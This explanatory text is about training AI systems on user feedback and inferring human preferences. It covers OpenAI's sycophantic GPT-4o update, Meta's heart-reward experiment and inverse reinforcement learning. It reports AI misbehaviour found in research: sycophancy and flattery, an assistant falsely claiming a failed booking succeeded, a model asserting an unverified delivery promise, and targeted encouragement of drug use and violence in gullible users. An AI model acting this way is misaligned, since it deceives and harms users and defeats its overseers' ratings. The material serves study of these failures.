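A purchase looks like a firmer sign of satisfaction than a message, because the customer has paid for something. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, used the logs of a shopping assistant on the Chinese retail site JD.com. They first trained a model on 6,303 sessions that had ended in a purchase. The model ranked the products that a search had found, and its reward depended on the position r of the product that the customer had bought:

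reward = 1 / log₂(r + 1)

The model scored 1 if it ranked the product first, 0.63 if second and 0.29 if tenth. It scored 0 if the product was not in its top ten, and −1 if its answer had the wrong format.

They then trained it on 7,437 turns in which the customer's next message or the way the session ended revealed what was wrong with the reply. A copy of the model that was given this later information scored each word of a new reply, and training moved the ordinary model towards those scores.

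In 698 test sessions, the trained model ranked the purchased product first 42.1% of the time, compared with 26.8% for the original. Another language model judged that its replies resolved the customer's problem in 60.2% of the test turns, up from 54.7%. These tests all used stored logs, so they show that the trained model predicts past purchases better, but not that new customers would be happier with it.

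The old assistant also influenced the behavior recorded in the logs. A customer may have bought a product because the assistant put it first, and the new model then earns a reward for recommending it again. The purchase reward doesn't account for returns, and it leaves out every session in which the customer found nothing worth buying.

One of the researchers' examples raises a further doubt. A customer wanted clothes delivered the same day, and the old assistant offered sets that would arrive the next day. The trained model recommended what appear to be some of the same sets and claimed they qualified for 30-minute delivery. The judging model counted the problem as solved, but a real customer could have found out that evening whether the claim was true.

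Each of these signals records something that users do for their own reasons, and designers have to guess what it implies about the assistant.

| Signal | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestion | The programmer found it worth inserting | They may delete it a minute later |
| Edit that stays in the code | Nobody has removed it yet | Nobody may have read it |
| Dissatisfied follow-up | The user complained | Users who give up may send nothing |
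| New attempt with feedback | The user asked for something different | They may have changed their mind |
| Purchase | The customer chose a product they had seen | They might have preferred one they never saw |

Explicit ratings avoid some of this guesswork, but they can reward flattery.

### Consent and the risk of a bad version

Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says the company may train on users' code, prompts and editor actions if they turn off a setting called Privacy Mode. With the setting on, Cursor does not train on their data. Cursor enables it by default for teams, while individuals have to check the setting themselves.

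Anthropic's *Data policies* make a similar distinction for its coding assistant. Consumers choose whether to allow training, and Anthropic does not train on commercial customers' code unless they choose to provide it.

These consent rules also affect what the model learns. If most teams keep Privacy Mode on, Cursor's live data will come mainly from individuals, who may care less about code review or consistency across a large project. Cursor also wants to use live training to tailor Composer to particular organisations, but those organisations would first have to let the company train on their code.

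Agreeing to share data is also different from agreeing to test new versions. Privacy Mode controls data sharing, but nothing in Cursor's description of it suggests that it stops users from being given test versions. A team that shares nothing could presumably still receive a bad update through Auto. Participants in the toothbrushing trial had at least enrolled in a registered study with a fixed procedure for updating the algorithm.

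Dzhulgakov acknowledges that live training is effectively a series of A/B tests and that strange output gives a real user a bad experience. The user loses time or has to repair the code, and Cursor risks losing the customer. If a faulty edit reaches a finished product, the people who use that product also bear some of the risk without having been asked.

Tests before each release reduce this danger, but they bring back some of the uncertainty that live training was meant to avoid. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* says that one of these tests, CursorBench, is meant to simulate the short requests and hard problems that coding agents face. Cursor therefore still depends on simulation to decide which versions are safe enough for users.

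Control of the data can also change after users have agreed to share it. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, had completed its purchase of the company. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports an internal inquiry, but an inquiry alone does not show that SpaceX received any confidential data.

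Cursor could reduce the risk to users by offering a version of Composer that changes less often and is tested for longer. Programmers working on medical or banking software could then choose that version, while others could opt in to the newest one.

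## The ChatGPT update that learned from thumbs-up ratings

ChatGPT users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whereas a coding assistant's developers have to guess from users' edits whether they were satisfied. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on these ratings when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

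*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with users, praise them or approve of their plans without good reason. It can be more harmful than empty praise. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### Four days in April

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The combined model did well in most automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it.

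Staff who tried the model by hand were less comfortable. Some said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good results, and it released the model because users had liked it.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the model's standing instructions. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

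The Decoder, summarising an investigation by The New York Times, reports that the version had won the A/B tests because users returned more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says its hands-on testers had not explicitly raised sycophancy. If the tone team did give that warning, a better test might not have prevented the release, because managers would still have had to act on a bad result.

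The ratings also cannot explain all of ChatGPT's flattery. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that company leaders were already getting strange emails in March from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. According to The Decoder, the version OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy.

### How harmless changes can add up

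OpenAI tentatively believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably made the shift worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It did not say how much weight each reward had.

Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs carry a share w of the total weight, then

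honest answer = 1.0 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w = 1 − 0.6w

flattering answer = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The two are equal at w = 4/9, so the flattering answer wins once thumbs carry more than about 44% of the weight.

Two changes can cross this threshold together when neither does so alone. Suppose OpenAI adds thumbs ratings with a weight of 0.5 to a main signal with a weight of 1. The ratings then have a third of the total weight, and the honest answer still scores higher. Suppose another change reduces the main signal's weight to 0.6. Without the thumbs ratings, this doesn't affect which answer scores higher. With both changes, the ratings have 45% of the total weight and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.81 to 0.80. A developer who tested each change separately would therefore miss the problem.

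### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta's research provides better evidence about cause and effect, because the researchers varied only the weight that training gave to user approval. Users of Meta's chatbot can mark a reply with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so they raised the proportion to 10% in the training data of a million examples.

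They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but each used a different weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
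| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The gain for the moderate version is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since one person may send many prompts.

Users often give a heart as they leave a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye too often, and in one conversation it did so repeatedly while the user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

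Han and colleagues' figures show that the version with the largest increase in hearts, 28%, was substantially less helpful, although they write that they maintained helpfulness and safety. They also found that the reward model gave lower scores to justified refusals and was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. A separate reward for safety can limit the penalty on refusals. The moderate version seems a reasonable compromise, though the researchers did not measure whether it agreed more with users who were wrong.

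### Three faults in approval as evidence

Suppose a user has written an angry resignation letter and asks ChatGPT whether to send it. ChatGPT praises the letter, and the user clicks thumbs-up. This rating could be misleading for three reasons.

The user may have misjudged the answer, for example if the letter gets the notice period wrong and ChatGPT did not mention it. Someone who knows employment law could catch this. The user may also have rated the answer too early and regret the letter a week later, in which case a later rating would be more accurate. Months of praise may also have changed what the user approves of, so that ordinary criticism now feels disrespectful. A later rating would not help then, because the assistant would already have influenced the person giving it.

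People often misjudge flattering answers. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on a problem with both a sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Most could not tell the two apart, and they rated both highly for helpfulness and reliability. But people can recognise flattery when a researcher asks about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as much more sycophantic than others, by 2.3 standard deviations. Users who press a thumbs-up button are not asked about flattery, and an assistant in ordinary use may flatter more subtly than one built for an experiment.

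Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. Those whose behaviour it endorsed felt 25% more strongly that they were right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better and were 13% more willing to use the assistant again. Fortune (2026) reports that people found the sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies about equally objective.

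The study did not include a neutral assistant, so part of the difference may come from the effect of criticism. It also measured what people said they would do about the conflict, not what they later did. Even so, a developer who relied on the ratings would have chosen the assistant that left people less willing to apologise.

Users may dislike disagreement more than they enjoy extra flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with GPT-5.4-mini. The model was instructed to put accuracy first, to be mildly sycophantic or to be very sycophantic, or was given no special instructions. Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.76 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the model without special instructions. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the uninstructed model.

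In a separate automatic test, a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer. By the end, the accuracy-first version still gave the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the very sycophantic version. The people rating the assistants did not see this test, so they did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. The instructions may also have made the accuracy-first version sound colder. If so, developers could recover some of the lost approval by making it disagree more kindly.

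### Training on users who reward harmful advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when users reward an assistant for harming them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training and at first gave mostly sound replies. Other language models simulated the users and rated each conversation. The researchers trained the assistant on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process.

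In therapy-style chats, the assistant learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted approval for them. In another setting, users asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to react badly when told about it, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A user misled in this way gives a thumbs-up that they would withdraw on learning they had no ticket.

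The researchers then changed the mix of therapy users so that only 2% would reward harmful encouragement. Their descriptions contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving the others appropriate advice.

Targeting pays even when very few users are susceptible. Suppose they rate harmful encouragement 0.9 and sound advice 0.3, while everyone else rates sound advice 0.8. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average of

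0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790

and encouraging only the susceptible users earns

0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802

Training favours the second policy, but a developer looking at the average would see only a 1.5% increase and might welcome it. An A/B test that compared averages would have the same weakness.

The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding standard safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. The assistant then stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, because their questions did not resemble the situations in which the assistant had learned to misbehave.

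This experiment shows what training can produce if such users exist, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions for the simulated ratings, and they describe the feedback in one of their four settings as unrealistic. Real people may give weaker clues about their vulnerability, and vulnerable users may seldom click a rating button. But an assistant that remembers months of conversations would have many more clues than a short description provides. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with real users because of cost and ethical problems.

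### Which version of the person should judge

Approval is even harder to interpret when the assistant can change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might do best by soothing her worries about her health, which would leave her truly satisfied with a result that horrifies her now.

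An ordinary reward function gives each step a single score. Carroll and colleagues make the score depend on the person's state of mind as well, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. They call this state θ and write the reward as

R_θ(s, a, s′)

The transition function becomes P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), because the agent's action can change the person (θ) as well as the situation (s). The same step can now have different scores under different values of θ, so the designer has to choose which θ to use for scoring.

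In one example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes this and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores more of the same at 100. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0. If each step counts at the score Bob gives it at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories earn

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

so changing Bob is the better policy. By his original standards, the same three steps are worth −300. Collecting more ratings would not resolve the conflict, because both versions of Bob report their preferences accurately.

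Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts. The table shows five of them.

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Changing them pays if they approve enough afterwards |
| The person at the end | Their earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The assistant may stop them from changing their mind |
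| The person as they would have become without the assistant | The assistant cannot help them develop in better ways |
| Every version, each of which must find the assistant's behaviour at least as good as doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

They conclude that each of the eight either allows undesirable influence or makes the assistant too cautious. Standard RLHF is closest to letting the person judge as they are after the interaction, because annotators rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

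Judging the assistant over a longer period does not reliably solve the problem. It discourages clickbait, which attracts attention at first and loses trust later, but it also gives the assistant more time to benefit from changing someone. In Bob's case, the change benefits the assistant only from the third step.

It matters less which version of a person is the judge when all versions would agree. Alice would presumably object to a false claim about a flight booking both before and after she changed her mind about food, so developers can forbid such deception without settling which version of her should decide her diet.

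Some evidence suggests that flattering assistants shift people's standards in practice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assistant every other day. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, they included a neutral assistant. People who used the sycophantic assistant became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

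These effects are small, and people did not spend less time with others. The trial also does not show that people came to want more flattery. But satisfaction with human company fell most clearly where the assistant came close to making people feel as understood as their friends did, which suggests that people were judging their friends by a new standard. Thumbs-up ratings could not reveal this drop in satisfaction, because users consistently felt better after talking to the sycophantic assistant.

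### OpenAI's remedies and the evidence since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test new models for sycophancy, give more weight to the impressions of hands-on testers, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when the A/B results were good. It also planned an early test phase for volunteers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also said the company would give long-term satisfaction much more weight and let users choose between personalities.

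The power to block a release most directly addresses what went wrong in April, because it lets testers' concerns overrule a popular result. Measuring long-term satisfaction should help when people give ratings too early. It would not help if the assistant has changed what satisfies them, and a poor measure could make matters worse. According to The Decoder, the sycophantic version won because of return visits, which look like a sign of long-term satisfaction.

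Letting users choose an assistant's personality would suit people who want to be challenged, but many would choose flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled assistants, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them best and was easy to talk to. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found a similar split in users' discussions of ChatGPT. About 9% raised serious concerns about sycophancy, while some other users valued it as emotional support.

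It is less clear whether sycophancy has fallen. The Star describes ChatGPT as safer by late 2025, while The Decoder notes that OpenAI brought back a warmer tone that October. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and other models, found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy on two of its measures, which is mildly reassuring but is not evidence of a decline.

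Naveed and Fain found that the much newer GPT-5.4-mini was often sycophantic, even without instructions to flatter. On questions with two possible answers, it chose the one that matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of questions, where 50% would be neutral. They also gave it 1,591 conflicts, each told once from each side. In about a quarter, it told both people they were not in the wrong.

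Both studies ran the models with the researchers' own instructions or none, so ChatGPT users may see more or less sycophancy than these figures suggest.

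## Inferring what people want from flawed choices

OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings recorded what users said they liked. An agent can also infer people's goals from what they do, which is the aim of *inverse reinforcement learning*. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting from behaviour and searching for a reward function that would explain it.

An agent trained by behaviour cloning copies the person, so it repeats their mistakes and has little guidance in situations they never faced. An agent that knows the person's goal can look for a better way to reach it.

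To infer the goal, the agent runs its model of human choice in reverse and looks for the best-fitting reward function R:

best R = the R that maximises the sum of log P(action | state, R) over all observed choices

Skalse and Abate note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that most methods assume one of three models of the person: they always choose the best option, are Boltzmann-rational, or balance reward against randomness in a closely related way (*maximum causal entropy*). None of the three allows for mistakes that follow a pattern.

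Some uncertainty about the reward is harmless. For example, doubling every reward does not change which behaviour is best. If the person is Boltzmann-rational and the data are unlimited, the inferred reward function will rank all policies in the same order as the true one, according to Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). If the person chooses in some other way, the inferred ranking can be wrong.

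### A walker who looks four steps ahead

Suppose Clara is at a fork in a path and can have only one of two rewards. The reward two steps to the left is worth 1 to her, and the reward eight steps to the right is worth 10. She plans only four steps ahead, so the right-hand path looks empty to her and she goes left.

An agent watching her knows that the left-hand reward is worth 1 and wants to find the value R of the other. It assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so

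P(left) = e¹ / (e¹ + e^R)

Clara would go left only about once in 8,100 times if R were 10, but 73% of the time if R were 0. Her choice is therefore about 5,900 times more probable if she does not value the right-hand reward at all.

Even a good initial guess does not protect the agent for long. Suppose it starts 99.9% sure that R = 10 and gives the remaining 0.1% to R = 0. After seeing Clara go left once, it considers R = 0 about 86% likely. After seeing her do so again, it puts the odds at about 35,000 to 1 in favour of R = 0. More data makes the agent surer of the wrong answer, and if it then tries to help Clara, it will lead her to the 1.

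An agent that knew about her four-step limit would draw no conclusion from these choices, because she would go left whatever R was. It would have to see her choose from closer to the right-hand reward, or ask her. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a similar case in a small grid. A short-sighted walker takes the nearer of two rewards, and an agent using a Boltzmann model of the walker infers that the farther one cannot be worth much more.

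Suppose the agent later sees Clara three steps from the right-hand reward, and she takes it. This suggests she is short-sighted, but a far-sighted person who hates walking more than a few steps would have made the same choices. A short-sighted Clara would be glad to hear about the 10, while a far-sighted Clara already knows about it and has decided against the walk.

### Every goal fits the same behaviour

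Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this ambiguity is completely general. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, the decision procedure that turns R into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

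The theorem holds even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so collecting more data cannot help. The table gives five explanations for why a man sets his alarm for six every night but sleeps until seven.

| How he decides | What he wants | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Plans sensibly, but gives in to temptation when the alarm rings | To get up at six | Help him get up |
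| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Exactly what he does at each moment | Leave him alone |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Anything except what he does | Stop him from doing what he does |
| Does the same thing whatever the rewards are | Nothing | It makes no difference |
| As in the first row, but with every aim reversed | To stay in bed | Help him stay in bed |

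All five predict the same behaviour, but most people would consider only the first sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, which scientists usually use to choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, does not work here.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a planner and a reward function can also produce the behaviour, by running the planner on the reward function, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The explanations in the second, third and fourth rows are barely longer than that description, because each adds only a line or two of code to it.

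The sensible explanation probably takes more bits to describe than an absurd one, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, an irrelevant number can affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Suppose the man's behaviour takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, an absurd explanation takes 100 more, and the sensible one takes 50,000 more. A standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so the absurd explanation would be 2 to the power of 49,900 times as probable as the sensible one under that rule.

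Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer, and they support this with examples of how complicated human biases are. Even without the conjecture, simplicity cannot distinguish a man who wants to get up from one who wants to stay in bed, because reversing both the planner and the reward function, as in the last row of the table, takes only a few extra symbols.

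### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these beliefs *normative assumptions* and argue that we could not have learned them from observation alone. They compare this to David Hume's argument that we can never derive what ought to be from facts about what is.

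The fairly modest assumption that people generally do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the last three rows of the table. It doesn't rule out the second row, because the man in that row always gets exactly what he wants. Excluding that row requires another modest assumption, for example that people sometimes regret their choices for good reason.

Knowing what a person was thinking might also help us infer what they want. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand that Bob can beat only with an unlikely pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better cards. Both goals lead her to call, even though they are exact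 opposites in this hand.

If we could see that Alice was calculating the odds from the cards, we would know that she wanted the money. But we could see this only if we could tell which activity in her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob's mood. Watching her play other hands would help in practice, but interpreting those hands also requires assumptions about how people behave.

Inverse reinforcement learning can still be useful, but the theorem shows that any method that works must assume something about people that cannot be tested against its data. Developers should therefore state that assumption and find out what happens when it is wrong.

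### Learning the biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to make as few assumptions as possible. They trained a neural network to imitate a person's planner, then searched for the reward functions that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour.

They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the researchers knew what the person wanted in some of the tasks, so the network could learn the person's biases there and apply them to the other tasks. In the other version, they assumed that the person was close to rational. The network first learned to imitate a perfectly rational planner, and training then adjusted the learned planner and the reward functions together.

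The experiments used simulated walkers in 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a positive or negative reward. Six of the walkers made no random errors. Of these, one was perfectly rational, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or prone to temptation in two different ways. The other six had the same habits plus Boltzmann noise. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations. The score is the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner collects when it uses the inferred reward function.

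| Method | Walkers without random errors | Walkers with random errors | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect rationality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network that learns biases from tasks with known goals | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network that starts from rationality, then learns biases | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
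| Exact calculation that assumes perfect rationality | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming a fixed model. But Shah and colleagues conclude that this benefit is much smaller than the loss in performance from using a neural network, which only approximates planning, instead of an exact calculation. Their results support this for walkers that made no random errors. When walkers made random errors, the exact calculation did badly, and its overall average was lower than that of either learning method.

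Patterned mistakes did less damage here than random ones. Even under the false assumption that the short-sighted and overconfident walkers were rational, the exact calculation scored at least 87% with each. Shah and colleagues suggest that a walker who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, however strange the route. A task where people never reach what they want, as at Clara's fork, would be much harder.

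Another test by Shah and colleagues illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. They trained the planner and reward functions together without first teaching the network to plan rationally. The inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum, but this version was the best at predicting what the walkers would do in grids with rearranged walls. For the perfectly rational walker, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 64% for the version that started from rationality. A developer who judged the models by how well they predicted behaviour would have chosen the one that had learned almost nothing about what the walkers wanted.

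### When irrationality helps

Irrational choices can reveal more about a person's goals than rational ones, provided the agent knows how the person is irrational. Chan and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated people, because measuring the accuracy of an inference requires knowing the person's true reward function. Asking real people what they want doesn't solve this, since their answers may be biased too.

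In one grid, a large reward is always worth 4, and a smaller one nearby is worth either 0 or 1. A rational walker takes the large reward in both cases, so an observer can't tell from its behaviour what the smaller one is worth. A walker that plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth 0. An agent that knows about this limit can infer the smaller reward's value from the walker's path.

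The same thing happened in a driving simulation, where the agent had to determine which of four reward functions a driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same with all four, and the agent gave the correct one a probability of about 25%, no better than guessing. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the probability rose to about 50%. With this shorter planning horizon, a driver who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, which revealed the preference.

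Chan and colleagues also ran a broader test of eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random environments. All except a distorted sense of gains and losses improved the inference at some strength, when the agent knew both the kind and the strength and saw enough behaviour.

The benefit disappeared when the agent assumed Boltzmann rationality but the person had some other bias. The agent's conclusions were then often worse than its initial guesses. Knowing the kind of bias but not its strength was usually still better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. For instance, an agent that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness did better than one that ignored short-sightedness.

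This is encouraging for tasks with one dominant and well-understood bias. But people have several biases at once, and researchers have not discovered all of them. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act irrationally when they demonstrate a task to a robot. They have not tried this, and the demonstrator would have to be irrational in exactly the way the robot expects.

### Fitting the error rate

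A less ambitious option is to keep the Boltzmann model and estimate its reliability parameter β. Many researchers set it to 1. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) instead told people what to aim for in a few practice tasks, observed how often they fell short, and chose the β that best explained the errors. The agent then used this β to infer unknown goals.

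In simulated grids, four practice goals with five pieces of feedback each were enough to fit β. When the simulated person was very unreliable, the fitted β gave much better results than β = 1 and nearly matched the results from the true value.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. As β rises, the probability that the model gives to a mistake under the person's true goal falls exponentially, so an agent that sees a mistake becomes confident that the goal is something else. If β is too low, the agent learns more slowly but is less easily misled. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 reduces the factor by which each of Clara's left turns favours the wrong answer from 5,900 to 1.8. This delays the error but does not correct it, because after 20 left turns the combined factor is still about 150,000.

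Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases, improving the results for short-sighted people and for people who care mainly about the most intense moment of an experience. It did not help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes, because no single value of β described their behaviour across different goals.

An agent using this method would not learn much about Clara either. If the researchers told her that the right-hand reward was worth 10, she would still go left every time. The best fit would be β = 0, which treats her choices as random and uninformative. This is safer than being confidently wrong, but it ignores her perfectly reliable choices among nearby rewards.

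Ghosal and colleagues tested the method on seven people. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals, using controls designed to slip. Fitting β improved what the agent learned from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit would be in general. The method also requires people to adopt a goal on request, which is easy in a grid game but much harder for something like how much they value their privacy.

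### How wrong the model can be

No model of people will be exactly right, so a developer needs to know how much error the inference can tolerate. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports one discouraging and one encouraging result.

An almost perfect model of how people choose can still lead to a terrible inference about what they want. Hong and colleagues show that when actions vary continuously, as with a steering wheel, they can always construct a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation, but whose inferred reward function is badly wrong. They do this by giving the person small quirks at exactly the actions in the data. Real people are unlikely to have quirks that match a dataset so precisely, so the result is less worrying than it first appears.

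The encouraging result is a limit on the error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average difference between the person and the model

The difference is the KL divergence between the person's choice probabilities and the model's, and c is a positive constant that is larger when choices depend more strongly on the reward. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward.

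This requires a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, making an option more valuable must never make the person less inclined to choose it. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. The condition also requires every choice to depend at least somewhat on the reward. At the fork, Clara's choice doesn't depend on the value of the right-hand reward, so the limit does not apply to her.

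Hong and colleagues tested the relationship with several simulated biases in grids and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a behaviour clone on the recordings. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, which would lead an agent that assumed good play to infer the wrong landing site. The error in the inferred site fell steadily as the researchers blended the clone into the agent's model.

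That test was quite easy. The only thing to infer was the horizontal position of the landing pad, and the clone served as both the person and the ideal model. The result shows that moving a model directly towards the truth helps, but researchers do not usually know which direction that is.

Skalse and Abate are much more pessimistic. Their 2022 paper asks which errors a model tolerates completely, in the sense that the inferred reward function still ranks all policies correctly. The answer is that the person must behave exactly as the model predicts for some reward function that ranks policies in the same order as the true one. The Boltzmann model therefore tolerates a wrong β, because someone who is twice as reliable looks exactly like someone who cares twice as much about everything. (This assumes unlimited data. Ghosal and colleagues found that β matters because their agent had only five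 pieces of feedback and had to decide how far to trust them.)

In the 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate also measure how large the errors can get. Their scale runs from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the two functions are exact opposites. They conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for instead measuring the distance between the numbers in two reward functions.

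The size of an error can depend heavily on how it is measured. Suppose tea is worth 0.01 more than coffee to someone with β = 1, who therefore chooses tea 50.25% of the time. If a slight habit lowers this to 49.75%, the agent infers that coffee is worth 0.01 more. This error is tiny by Hong and colleagues' measure, because the inferred values are barely off, but it is the largest possible on Skalse and Abate's scale, because the ranking has reversed.

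If the person hardly cares which drink they get, the mistake does them almost no harm and the more relaxed view seems right. But an almost even split can also come from someone who cares a great deal and chooses erratically, like a patient who keeps changing their mind about an operation. The mistake could then be disastrous, and the agent can't tell from the choices alone which kind of person it is dealing with.

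### Using several kinds of evidence

An agent can protect itself against one bias by using feedback that the bias does not affect. Clara fails at the fork because she has to plan. If the agent asks which of the two things she would rather have, she does not have to plan, and her answer shows that she values the one on the right more.

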